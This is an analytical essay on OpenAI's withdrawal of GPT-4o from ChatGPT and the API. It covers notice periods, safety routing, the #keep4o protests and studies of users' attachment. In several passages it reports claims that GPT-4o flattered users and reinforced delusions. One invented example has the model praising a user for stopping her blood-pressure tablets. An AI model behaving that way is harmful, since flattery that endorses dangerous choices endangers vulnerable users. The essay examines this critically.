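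The closest evidence on harm from removal comes from Replika, an app that offers AI companions. Keeman and Keeman describe a Harvard Business School study in which users were more satisfied with their relationship with Replika than with most of their human relationships, apart from close family. About 37% called it a partner. When an update abruptly changed how Replika behaved, users reported loss, betrayal and emotional harm. A second study found reactions like grief and reduced trust after such changes.

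Replika attracts people who want a companion, so these proportions are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users as a whole. They are more relevant to the minority who used GPT-4o as a companion. That group's distress in August was probably genuine, and OpenAI knew enough about their attachment to predict it.

OpenAI was in a good position to measure both effects. Free users lost GPT-4o in August, while subscribers soon got it back. With suitable privacy protections, the company could have compared signs of distress in the two groups before and after each change. The comparison would have been imperfect because people who chose to pay were different from those who did not, but OpenAI would still have learned more from it than it can from testimonials or lawsuits.

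The harm that removing a model causes users is mainly a reason to withdraw it carefully. If GPT-4o endangered some users, their attachment was a reason to give them notice, support and time, but it could not justify keeping the model forever. If GPT-4o was no more dangerous than its successor, attachment was a much stronger reason to keep it, because removing it would hurt people without protecting anyone.

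### A less safe model for subscribers

OpenAI had openly withdrawn models over their behavior in April and June 2025. But when it removed GPT-4o in August, it cited simplicity, and it restored the model because users asked for it. Restoring GPT-4o made sense only if OpenAI thought the risk acceptable, but OpenAI did not explain in its August announcements why it would be acceptable.

By the autumn, OpenAI was treating GPT-4o as the weaker model for people in distress, since it routed their messages to GPT-5. Companies sell adults less safe versions of many products, and this can be defensible if customers know about the risk and the seller takes reasonable steps to limit it. Safety routing was one such step, but OpenAI did not clearly tell subscribers about the risk that made it necessary.

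Routing may also have been weakest where GPT-4o posed the most risk. Turley said ChatGPT switched models one message at a time. In Keeman and Keeman's retiree scenario, the danger built up gradually through loneliness and growing dependence, so any single message might not have looked like an emergency. A router could miss this pattern unless it considered the whole conversation.

Payment was a poor way to decide who kept access. People may subscribe because GPT-4o helps them or because they depend on it. If the model was harmful, OpenAI protected free users but left its most attached customers exposed. If it was helpful, people who could not afford $20 a month lost that help. Age checks, a plain warning about the model's known weaknesses and a fixed period to move to another model would have addressed the risk more directly. The Raines and the plaintiffs in many of the other suits accuse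 OpenAI of knowing about a danger and not telling its users. A warning would have answered that accusation, at least for the months after August.

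## 2026: the second retirement from ChatGPT and the end of API access

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for a second time on 13 February. It would also remove GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini that day. OpenAI included the date in its release notes, which had never included Altman's promise of "plenty of notice".

OpenAI gave two reasons for the timing. First, it said it had used feedback from some Plus and Pro subscribers to improve GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and had added settings for tone, warmth and enthusiasm. These subscribers had said they liked GPT-4o's warmth and needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to another model. Second, it said GPT-5.2 now accounted for most use and only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), the new settings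 probably wouldn't be enough for GPT-4o's most loyal users.

OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after it removed GPT-4o, so anyone who had switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 in February had to switch again.

The announcement did not give safety as a reason, although OpenAI was by then defending itself against the families' lawsuits. In November 2025, one of its researchers, who posts as Roon, had publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and said he hoped it would die soon, VentureBeat reported. He later apologized for the wording but still argued that the model was prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions. If OpenAI agreed, it had a good reason to act quickly. But it left GPT-4o in the API and let workplace customers keep it until April, which looks more like routine cleanup than a response to danger.

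### Whether fifteen days was plenty

ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users* reported the new date and recalled Altman's promise of "plenty" of notice. He had never said how long that was, so the best way to judge the notice is to compare it with what OpenAI gave in other cases.

| What ended | Announced | Ended | Interval (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
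| GPT-5 Instant and Thinking in ChatGPT | November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | About 3 months |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, individual subscribers | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4o in workplace customers' Custom GPTs | 29 January 2026 | 3 April 2026 | 64 days |
| chatgpt-4o-latest in the API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 in the API | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 days |
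| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 (planned) | 92 days |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o left ChatGPT on the same day, but OpenAI gave GPT-5's users three months' notice and GPT-4o's users fifteen days. That is close to the two weeks' notice OpenAI now gives as an example for preview models in the API, which it advises businesses not to depend on.

OpenAI could reply that GPT-4o's users had had warning since August, when Altman said its future would depend on how much people used it. They also had six extra months with the model, whereas OpenAI retired GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about three months after releasing their respective successors. But OpenAI didn't give subscribers a retirement date until 29 January. When it told developers in November that chatgpt-4o-latest would end, a spokesperson stressed that this applied only to the API and that the company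 had announced no schedule for ChatGPT. *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), from the users campaigning to save the model, claims that Altman said in a livestream on 29 October that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o".

Fifteen days is also shorter than a monthly billing period. A subscriber who renewed on 28 January because of GPT-4o learned the next day that it would be gone for about half the month they had just paid for. By any ordinary reading, OpenAI broke its promise. It did announce the date in advance, an improvement on August, but it could have given three months' notice without changing anything else about its plan.

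Workplace customers again got better terms. According to OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, customers on Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could use GPT-4o inside Custom GPTs until 3 April. Companies with internal assistants built on GPT-4o therefore had seven more weeks to test a replacement than individuals who had built Custom GPTs for their own writing.

Old conversations stayed in users' accounts, but newer models continued them. ITPro reported in January that GPT-5.2 would take over, and the help page later named GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro. OpenAI automatically moved Custom GPTs to the nearest equivalent models. ChatGPT's voice and image features did not change because, OpenAI said, they used a base model similar to GPT-4o but not the text model it was retiring.

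By Wu's count, GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 641 days, from its release to 13 February. The count includes the few days in August 2025 when the model was missing and excludes its later use in workplace Custom GPTs.

### The petition and the protests

The largest petition, *Please Keep GPT-4o Available on ChatGPT*, began on Change.org in April 2025, before the first removal. It passed 20,000 signatures after the January announcement and had 23,930 by 11 October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

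On 10 February the organized movement, Keep4o, issued its press release. Keep4o demanded that OpenAI restore the older models, publish the weights of their text versions, and apologize for breaking its promises, rerouting messages and allowing employees to mock users. If OpenAI did not agree by the end of 12 February, members would cancel their subscriptions together the next day.

The movement also accused OpenAI of adding an instruction to GPT-4o's system prompt after the announcement, telling the model to present the move to its successor as "positive, safe, and beneficial". The accusation is plausible, but it is unproven because OpenAI does not publish these prompts and text that users extract from a chatbot may be partly invented.

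OpenAI kept to its retirement date. Some users posted screenshots of their cancellations, though these can't show how many people left. On 28 February more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. They carried signs, brought several hundred paper cranes and put up messages about how GPT-4o had helped in daily life. In August 2025, protest had brought the model back within a week. This time OpenAI had newer models it considered adequate and usage figures to support its decision.

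### What 0.1% of users means

OpenAI did not say which users it had counted. Free users could not select GPT-4o, so including them makes the share of people who chose it look much smaller. Keep4o called this "denominator inflation".

Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*, a Greek report based on TechCrunch's coverage, applied the percentage to 800 million weekly users and got about 800,000 people. OpenAI did not publish the share of users who paid. The estimate by dbreunig from August 2025 was about 5%, with a likely range of 3% to 8%. If everyone who paid had access, the share of them choosing GPT-4o on a given day was 0.1% divided by the paying share:

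| Share of users who pay | Paying users, out of 800 million | Share of them choosing GPT-4o each day |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 24 million | 3.3% |
| 5% | 40 million | 2% |
| 8% | 64 million | 1.25% |

OpenAI may instead have divided by the number of people who used ChatGPT that day, in which case there were fewer than 800,000 GPT-4o users. Paying customers probably make up a larger share of daily users than of weekly users, because they have more reason to use ChatGPT often. If they were 10% of that day's users, for example, 1% of them chose GPT-4o.

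OpenAI might also have already excluded free users, in which case 0.1% of about 40 million subscribers would be about 40,000 people. That seems less likely because the petition had more than 20,000 signatures around that time, about half that number, although signers did not have to be subscribers.

A daily figure also undercounts people who didn't use the model every day. If each person who relied on GPT-4o opened it one day in four, an average of 800,000 users a day would mean 3.2 million people in all. This matters especially for creative work, because a novelist may use a favorite model heavily for a week and then not at all for a month.

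How many people chose GPT-4o depended on convenience as well as preference. A separate petition launched on 2 February pointed out that ChatGPT had been moving users to GPT-5 automatically for months, and that they had to switch back by hand to use GPT-4o. Safety routing may have discouraged others, since selecting GPT-4o no longer guaranteed an answer from it. OpenAI's figure therefore can't show how many people would have used GPT-4o if it had been as easy to reach as GPT-5.2.

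Still, the figure supports OpenAI's main claim. Even if only 3% of users paid, more than 96% of subscribers did not choose GPT-4o on a typical day, so OpenAI had a reasonable case that most customers would not notice the removal. It left out how much the remaining users depended on the model and what serving them for another three months would have cost. A small group costs less to serve than a large one, unless each model needs many GPUs even when few people use it, and OpenAI did not say whether GPT-4o did.

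### The version that disappeared from the API

In its January announcement, OpenAI said there would be no changes in the API "at this time". It did not mention that chatgpt-4o-latest, the API alias that tracked ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o, would be retired in 19 days. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists its last day as 17 February, one day later than VentureBeat had reported. The version that ChatGPT users knew was due to leave ChatGPT and the API within four days of each other.

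Only older, dated snapshots of GPT-4o stayed in the API after 17 February, the newest from November 2024. The help page had said GPT-4o would remain in the API, and models with that name did, but subscribers could no longer get the version they had used in ChatGPT.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to end the alias. VentureBeat reported that the company regarded it as a legacy system with relatively low API use, and that GPT-4o's standard price per input token was twice GPT-5.1's. OpenAI recommended gpt-5.1-chat-latest as a replacement, then shut that down on 23 July 2026, so developers who followed the advice in February had to move again about five months later.

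By contrast, OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that GPT-4.5 would leave the API on 14 July 2025, but a spokesperson said it would stay in ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API*. Removal from one service therefore does not reliably predict removal from the other, and people who depend on a model have to check both services.

In April 2026 OpenAI emailed developers a long list of models it would shut down, including the first GPT-4o snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-05-13. The company said it wanted to improve reliability and simplify the choice of models. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, one developer replied that this was "simply not a good enough reason" to remove models people had relied on for years. Others had fine-tuned older models (trained them further on their own examples) and would have to start again. The snapshot was due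 to shut down on 23 October, and by November OpenAI no longer listed it among upcoming shutdowns.

### Three months' notice where the policy promised six

On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that the last two dated text snapshots of GPT-4o would stop working on 14 January 2027. The announcement also covered GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Fine-tuned versions will stop working on the same date. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all five snapshots.

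OpenAI's own policy promises longer. It sets these minimum periods between notice and shutdown:

- **Generally available models:** six months.
- **Specialized variants and image generation models:** three months.
- **Preview models:** much less, for example two weeks.

The exact date OpenAI adopted these minimums is unclear, but they were on its *Deprecations* page by early June 2026, at least four months before the October notice. The policy therefore already applied, and under the six-month rule the two snapshots should have stayed available until 14 April 2027.

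The three-month category does not seem to fit these snapshots. OpenAI's examples of the specialized variants it covers are models for chat products, coding and deep research, while the snapshots are ordinary dated versions of a general model. OpenAI revised the policy sometime between August and November to add image generation models to the category, but not older text models.

The policy also allows shorter notice when "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", but OpenAI did not invoke this exception in the October listing. The listing treats GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 the same way, and OpenAI left all the models running for another three months, which makes an urgent safety concern about GPT-4o seem less likely, despite the lawsuits. If there was one, OpenAI should have said so, because otherwise customers cannot tell whether it used the exception or broke its policy.

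OpenAI has shown it can follow the rule. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 in June and for GPT-5.1 on 1 October, two weeks before the GPT-4o notice. On 30 October someone started a thread on OpenAI's developer forum whose title described the January shutdown as "without required notice". The thread had no replies by mid-November.

Some large customers may be able to keep using a retired model. Under OpenAI's policy, developers can ask its sales team about dedicated capacity (computing power reserved for one customer) after a shutdown. OpenAI does not promise this for GPT-4o or give a price. In January, everyone else will lose access to the last fixed GPT-4o text models that outsiders can test.

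### Requests to release the weights

After OpenAI decided to stop running GPT-4o, supporters of the model began asking for its weights so that others could run it. The petition of 2 February asked OpenAI to release the weights and architecture for non-commercial research. By October it had 472 signatures, far fewer than the petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Most supporters probably wanted a working service, and few can run a large model themselves.

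In late July a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organization, asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under the Apache 2.0 license, which also permits commercial use. The version was well chosen because it is probably the one users lost in August 2025. If OpenAI was not ready to release the weights, the coalition wanted a public promise not to delete them.

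On 7 October a longtime supporter who posts as BlueBeba proposed a general archive policy for retired models, starting with GPT-4o. Under the proposal, OpenAI would release the trained model but keep the training data, methods and internal tools. BlueBeba compared this to sharing a finished dish without the recipe, and argued that OpenAI could hardly call the model too outdated to keep running and also too valuable to release.

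OpenAI could consistently believe that GPT-4o was too costly to keep offering and that releasing its weights would still reveal useful things to competitors. A release would also be irreversible. OpenAI could not add a safety router to copies running on other people's computers, correct their behavior, or withdraw them if they harmed someone. This is a serious objection for a company facing lawsuits over the model's conversations with vulnerable people.

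The coalition argued that the risk was low because OpenAI's 2024 safety report on GPT-4o had rated the model low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomous action. Those ratings are relevant to criminal misuse of the weights, but they do not measure flattery or emotional dependence, the dangers at issue in the lawsuits. The report also came out months before the version the coalition wanted. A release limited to qualified researchers would address part of this problem and let outsiders test the plaintiffs' claims, but it would do little for people who missed GPT-4o as a companion.

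Preserving the weights privately would be much easier to justify. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026. A similar promise from OpenAI would not give anyone access to GPT-4o now, but it would keep later research or a limited return possible. QbitAI reported that OpenAI had not responded to the campaign's requests as of 11 October 2026.

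## What the protesters said they had lost

Petition signatures and canceled subscriptions show that people opposed the removal of GPT-4o, but not why. To find the reasons, several researchers have collected and classified users' posts, mostly on X under the hashtag #keep4o.

### Reliance on a tool and attachment to a companion

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the 1,482 public English posts and replies that 381 accounts made with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, the first days of the protest. Two researchers read them all and marked each for ten features, such as whether the writer treated GPT-4o as a companion or used it to get more work done.

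Lai grouped the features under two headings. Instrumental dependency means relying on the model to get things done. One user who worked with GPT-4o in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". Relational attachment means bonding with the model as a companion. Another user, who had a companion named Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui".

About 13% of the posts expressed instrumental dependency and 27% expressed attachment. The 6.3% that expressed both made up nearly half of the dependency posts.

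The 13% is a poor measure of dependence on the chatbot for work. Most of it comes from a feature called "personal relevance", which appeared in 9.6% of posts and covers feeling confident, valued and understood when using the chatbot. That sounds closer to attachment than to work. Only 3.7% of posts mentioned productivity or handing over tasks.

But Lai's features were also much better at detecting attachment than complaints about quality. Eight of the ten concern users' feelings or social lives, and none covers a plain complaint that GPT-5 gave worse answers. About 59% of the posts had none of the ten features. Many of these may have been slogans, but a post complaining only that GPT-5's prose was dull would also have been among them.

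Attachment may be undercounted as well. The most common feature, found in 33% of posts, was treating GPT-4o as more than a tool. Lai's total for attachment is below 33%, so it must exclude this feature.

All of these are percentages of posts, not people. Ten accounts wrote 28.1% of the posts, and one wrote 79, while more than half of all accounts posted only once. A few very active users could have shifted the results.

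### The evidence on lost choice

Lai also wanted to explain why personal complaints turned into collective demands. Psychologists use the term reactance for the urge to resist when someone openly takes away a freedom. If reactance was the cause, posts about losing the choice of model should have appealed to users' rights more often than other posts. To test this, Lai scored every post on how much it expressed a loss of choice.

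| Score | Meaning | Example of wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mention of lost choice | |
| 1 | A sudden change, without saying that users had lost a choice | "suddenly changed" |
| 2 | A direct statement that users cannot choose | "no option" |
| 3 | Language of force | "forced", "dictated" |

A program searched for such phrases and assigned the highest score it found. It used other word lists to identify rights-based protest, with terms such as "democracy" and "user control", and relational protest, with terms such as "grief", "betrayal" and "soul".

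Lai compared the groups using risk ratios, which divide one group's percentage by the other's. Rights-based protest appeared in 27.7% of posts that scored 1 or more and 14.9% of posts that scored 0, a ratio of about 1.85. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The brackets in the table give 95% confidence intervals, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data.

| Posts compared | Rights-based protest | Relational protest |
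|---|---|---|
| Scores 1 to 3 with score 0 | 1.85 (1.28 to 2.68) | 1.44 (0.91 to 2.28) |
| Scores 2 and 3 with scores 0 and 1 | 2.05 (1.42 to 2.97) | 1.12 (0.64 to 1.96) |

Posts about lost choice were about twice as likely to appeal to rights. They may have been no more likely to express grief or betrayal (relational protest), since both intervals for that kind of protest include 1, which would mean no difference. Lai concludes that lost choice was linked selectively to rights-based protest, but the data support this only weakly. The intervals for the two kinds of protest overlap, and the study could have missed a real link to relational protest.

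The result for the higher scores also depends on very few posts. The 41 posts that scored 2 appealed to rights no more often than those that scored 0 or 1, but 16 of the 31 posts that scored 3 did. Lai calls this jump suggestive.

These figures show an association, which could arise even if the loss of choice caused no one to protest about rights. Someone who already thought of the dispute in terms of rights would be more likely to write "forced". Longer posts are more likely to match both lists. The lists may also overlap, since "removed without consent" is an example of a score of 3 and "consent" is an example of rights-based protest. Lai acknowledges that the design cannot establish causes, but calls the loss of choice "a key catalyst" in the abstract.

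Lai's two coders scored every post for lost choice, and the program caught only about 10% of the posts in which they found it. The published accuracy figures imply that the program flagged about 83 posts and the coders about 665, so nearly 600 posts in the comparison group mentioned lost choice, in the coders' judgment. The coders also labeled rights-based protest, so Lai could have calculated the ratios from their labels, which would have been a better test.

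The coders' count may be more informative than the ratios. In that count, about 45% of the posts referred to lost choice in some way, including posts that only complained of a sudden change, while 27% expressed attachment. About 23% met the stricter standard of a score of 2 or 3 for lost choice.

### Eight months of posts

Wu followed the hashtag for much longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, leaving out replies and reposts. Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify the posts by a set of written rules, and the model labeled 57,419 of them clear enough to classify.

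Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it, 36.7% cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, the most common reason. A post could count toward two reasons. GPT-4o's style and the quality of its replies came next at 30.6%, followed by users' rights (29.2%), the lack of an equivalent replacement (28.2%) and wider social values (25.2%). Only 11.4% cited personalized help or a history of working together, and nearly two-thirds of those posts also cited trust or the relationship. Like Lai, Wu found that practical reliance and attachment often appeared in the same post.

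Wu also recorded what people demanded. The table lists the most common demands among the 27,560 posts that made one, and how often posts with each demand cited the relationship or users' rights as a reason.

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand | Of these, cited trust or the relationship | Of these, cited users' rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform accountability | 46.26% | 8.9% | 37.9% |
| Restored or continued access to GPT-4o | 42.14% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
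| An end to routing and other changes in behavior | 20.85% | 12.3% | 15.2% |
| User control over the choice of model | 19.82% | 10.7% | 50.4% |
| An end to the stigmatizing of GPT-4o's users | 12.93% | 38.1% | 15.6% |
| Respect for the rights and welfare of people or AI | 12.23% | 41.0% | 22.3% |
| Fair notice and an adequate replacement | 11.62% | 7.4% | 43.9% |

Demanding accountability here means asking OpenAI to disclose and explain major changes, respond to users and take responsibility for the effects. Posts that only expressed distrust did not count. Surprisingly for a movement named for keeping a model, more posts demanded accountability than access, and nearly 16,000 posts made other demands without asking for access. Only 311 posts asked for compensation or another specific remedy.

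The lead is small, though, at 1,135 posts, and it depends partly on how Wu counted. Wu did not count hashtags as demands, so if a user told OpenAI to explain itself and ended the post with "#keep4o", the post counted only toward accountability, even though the user was also asking OpenAI to keep the model. Users evidently wanted explanations as well as access, but these figures can't show which they wanted more.

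The classification also needs more checking. So far, one person who had not helped write the rules has reclassified the reasons in 200 posts, and Wu compared that person's labels with the majority labels from five AI models. On average, the person and the models shared about 72% of the reasons that either assigned to a post. That is reasonable agreement for short, informal posts, but Wu has not yet run these checks on the demands, so nobody knows how often GPT-4o mini labeled one demand as another. Wu, who works independently, says the whole collection will be reclassified if later tests favor a different model.

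Wu reports the reasons and demands as totals for all eight months, so readers can't tell whether calls for accountability grew after users discovered safety routing or after OpenAI gave fifteen days' notice of the second removal. Posting peaked around that removal in February 2026, so the totals probably reflect users' anger in those weeks more than their shock in August.

### Japanese and English posts

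Attachment also seems to have been a more common theme among Japanese speakers than English speakers. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, more than 90% of them from X. Naito searched for terms such as "4o" and "gpt4o" and put each post into one of six categories. Attachment was the main category for 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The English posts included more jokes, insults and criticism of OpenAI's conduct.

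A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but the method may have exaggerated it. Naito and an AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, classified the posts separately, and Naito settled the 27 disagreements. The rule was to put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, and Naito found that posts with an ambiguous emotional tone were more common in Japanese. If half of the disagreements were Japanese posts that Naito wrongly counted as attachment, the Japanese share would fall to about 60%, still well above the English share.

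The Cohen's kappa that Naito reports for agreement with the AI model, 0.82, also has a problem. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. But the two disagreed on 18% of the posts, so 0.82 is their rate of agreement before that subtraction, and kappa should be lower.

Naito attributes the difference to culture, arguing that Japanese speakers tend to define themselves more through their relationships, but did not test this. Japanese and English speakers may use X differently, or Naito's searches may have found different kinds of users in each language. The comparison is more useful as a warning that the protest as a whole may have involved more attachment than Lai found, since Lai's results cover only English posts.

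### Reactions on Reddit

Reddit posts are a better guide to how ChatGPT users in general reacted, because people did not have to join a campaign to be included. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) analyzed 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI, written between October 2022 and December 2025. For each new OpenAI model, it compared posts from the 46 days before release with posts from the 46 days after. An AI model classified each post as positive, neutral or negative toward the model it mentioned. On 150 test posts, its classifications matched the majority judgment of three human readers 82% of the time.

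After the release of GPT-5, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive ones fell by 3.5. No other OpenAI release since the original ChatGPT was received as badly. When GPT-4 came out in 2023, the negative share fell by 3.6 points. The period measured after GPT-5's release ended on 22 September, before users discovered safety routing, so complaints about routing can't explain the rise in negative posts.

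Rahimzadeh and colleagues also found that complaints about removed features and forced upgrades often occurred together. Complaints about declining performance, unexpected downgrades and inconsistent behavior also rose. The researchers treat the complaints about removal and forced upgrades as relational, because many users described losing a companion. But they define a forced-upgrade complaint as one about having to use a newer model or being unable to choose an older one. This describes a loss of choice, which a programmer with no attachment to GPT-4o could also have complained about. The relational interpretation relies on their reading of 20 sample posts for each kind of complaint.

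When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November, the negative share fell by 4.3 points and the positive share rose by 3.1. The researchers call this a partial recovery, since complaints eased but enthusiasm did not return.

People who post about AI on Reddit are probably more technical than most ChatGPT users, and 86% of the posts about OpenAI's models came from a single forum, r/ChatGPT. According to the main text, the comparison also includes only posts that mention a single model. Anyone who wrote that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o mentioned two, so the study may have excluded many of the most relevant complaints.

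### Whom the posts represent

Despite their different methods, the studies all found both attachment and other complaints. Neither study of the hashtag found that any one motive accounted for most posts. Lai, Wu, and Rahimzadeh and colleagues all found people objecting to how OpenAI had made the change as well as to what they had lost. Lai noticed few stories of moving to another service, and in Wu's much larger collection only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives.

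None of this shows how common these views were among all ChatGPT users, or even among those who preferred GPT-4o. People who liked GPT-5 had no reason to write "#keep4o", and most people who were mildly annoyed probably didn't bother. Wu's 6,270 accounts equal less than 1% of the roughly 800,000 people who may have chosen GPT-4o each day in January 2026.

Collecting more posts would not solve this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of 10,000 GPT-4o users are attached to the model. If one in ten of the attached users posts under the hashtag, and one in a thousand of the others does, there will be 100 attached posters and 9 others. Attached users will make up about 92% of the posters but only 10% of the users. Ten times as many posts collected the same way would give a more precise estimate of the share among posters, but it would still overstate the share among all users.

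The posts could also understate the loss, because some people may have been too embarrassed to tell strangers that they missed a chatbot, especially after others had mocked the protesters. As Lai points out, posts on X are public performances, so users may have exaggerated grief or anger to get OpenAI's attention. A survey of randomly selected users would be much better evidence, particularly if OpenAI drew the sample from people who had used GPT-4o often.

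### Whether the protest was mainly grief

Many people interpret the protest as grief for a companion. Keeman and Keeman suggest that research on AI companions supports this view of the protest as a grief reaction and "not a rational assessment of capability loss".

Some users were clearly grieving. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit forum for people with AI companions, quotes a user who wrote, "I am grieving because they are nothing like themselves on GPT-5." In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), an interviewee who admitted to depending emotionally on ChatGPT said that GPT-5 had "no compassion". But both sources concern people with AI companions, so they cannot show how typical such feelings were. Even in the Reddit forum, some users said they had carried their companion over to GPT-5.

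Attachment was common in the broader collections but, except in Naito's Japanese sample, did not account for most posts. Lai's coders found it in 27% of English posts, or at least 33% when the feature Lai left out is included. In Wu's collection, 37% of the posts that gave a reason cited trust or the relationship. Among posts that demanded accountability, fewer than one in ten cited either, while more than a third cited users' rights.

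The reaction also seems to have been milder than the one to Replika's removal of erotic roleplay in 2023, when users did mainly lose a companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compares that change with the arrival of GPT-5 and reports that Replika's users expressed more sadness and more often described the complete loss of a persona. In both groups, signs of poor mental health were more common in posts by people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to. Grief is therefore a better description of a substantial minority of the protesters than of the protest as a whole.

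Keeman and Keeman also contrast grief and rational assessment too sharply. A person can miss a companion and still be right that the new model writes worse fiction.

### Whether it was ordinary annoyance

The opposite reading is that people always complain when a familiar product changes, then get used to it. The Reddit results give this some support, since complaints about performance rose after GPT-5 and the mood improved with GPT-5.1. The size of the backlash doesn't rule this out either. DeepSeek's R1 release in January 2025 raised the negative share by 16 points, more than GPT-5 did, largely because heavy demand kept making the service fail.

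Posting under #keep4o peaked six months after the first removal, when ordinary annoyance should have faded. Annoyance also doesn't explain why so many users wrote about betrayal, or why they asked for explanations and a say in later decisions. The people on Reddit and those who kept using the hashtag were probably different groups. Many ChatGPT users may have been annoyed for a few weeks, while a much smaller number stayed attached, angry or both.

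Research on other AI companions also suggests that such changes can do more than annoy users. Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examined 30 changes or shutdowns on 19 services, including ChatGPT, in *Disrupted Companionship*. On average, expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts in the related Reddit forums rose immediately afterward. However, the researchers included most kinds of change only if users had already reacted badly, so the average overstates the effect of a typical change. The study also measured what people wrote, not their health, and most of the services, unlike ChatGPT, were built for companionship.

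Do and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people had an immersive conversation with an AI. Those who were warned before it ended felt less loss than those whose conversation ended suddenly, and the difference was larger among those who were more attached. The experiment supports the protesters' view that how a company ends access matters as well as what it takes away, though it tested only advance warning, not the choice of model.

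Loss of choice fits the evidence better than either popular explanation of the protests, because users could make that complaint whether or not they were attached to GPT-4o. Someone who had lost a confidant and someone who had lost an editing tool could both object that OpenAI had decided for them and ask the company to explain its decision.

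## Who answers for behavior when the model behind a name changes

By Wu's count, people who posted under #keep4o asked OpenAI to account for its decisions slightly more often than they asked for the model back. To hold a developer to account for a model's behavior, people need to know which model answered and when it last changed. They need to be able to reproduce the behavior, because otherwise the only evidence is a user's screenshot and the developer's denial. They need a standard that separates a fault from a reply someone merely disliked. They also need a way to respond, whether by complaining to someone who has to reply, leaving, or suing.

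OpenAI changed what "GPT-4o" meant to users in several ways, and each left different conditions unmet.

| Condition | Updated alias (April 2025) | Announced replacement (February 2026) | Hidden routing (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing which model answered | Users saw the name but not the version | Met | Users had to ask or find a note on the reply |
| Knowing when it changed | OpenAI logged the update for ChatGPT but not for the API | Met | No start date, and the model could change with each message |
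| Reproducing the behavior | Impossible for outsiders once the alias moved | Possible until the retirement date | Unreliable, since the same words could go to another model |
| Having a standard | Model Spec | Model Spec | Model Spec for the reply, but no published test for the switch |
| Being able to respond | Complaints worked within days | Users could complain or leave, but GPT-4o did not return | Users could not object to a switch they had not noticed |

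The announced replacement was better for accountability, but it also set a deadline for collecting evidence. Someone who realized in March 2026 that GPT-4o had given them bad advice in January could name the model and say when it was replaced, but could no longer run it in ChatGPT. The August 2025 replacement was worse because OpenAI gave no advance notice and the new name, GPT-5, covered several models.

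Hidden routing does the most damage because it also weakens the evidence about the model users chose. If GPT-5 wrote an unknown share of the replies in GPT-4o conversations, testimonials, complaints and tests based on those conversations are less reliable evidence about GPT-4o.

### A complaint about a reply of 28 September 2025

In an invented case, a subscriber selects GPT-4o on 28 September 2025. She writes that she feels terrible and has stopped taking her blood-pressure tablets because they made her dizzy. The reply praises her for listening to her body and does not suggest calling a doctor. Two days later she faints at work, then complains to OpenAI that GPT-4o gave her dangerous advice.

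She can show her message and the reply, and a screenshot could show that the menu read "GPT-4o". To find out which model wrote the reply, she would have to check the note under it or extract the hidden technical data, which few people would know how to do. Her message was emotional, so the router may well have sent it to GPT-5, in which case her complaint names the wrong model.

If she waits several months, her complaint may fail for a different reason. *The Bug Report Against a Model Version You No Longer Serve* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes an engineer who tries the customer's prompt on the current model, gets a different answer and closes the complaint as "cannot reproduce". The post recommends recording the model version in the complaint, sending such cases to the team that retired the version, and deciding in advance what to tell a customer when the fault was real but the model is gone.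 This is one engineer's advice to software businesses, but her complaint could easily fail in the same way.

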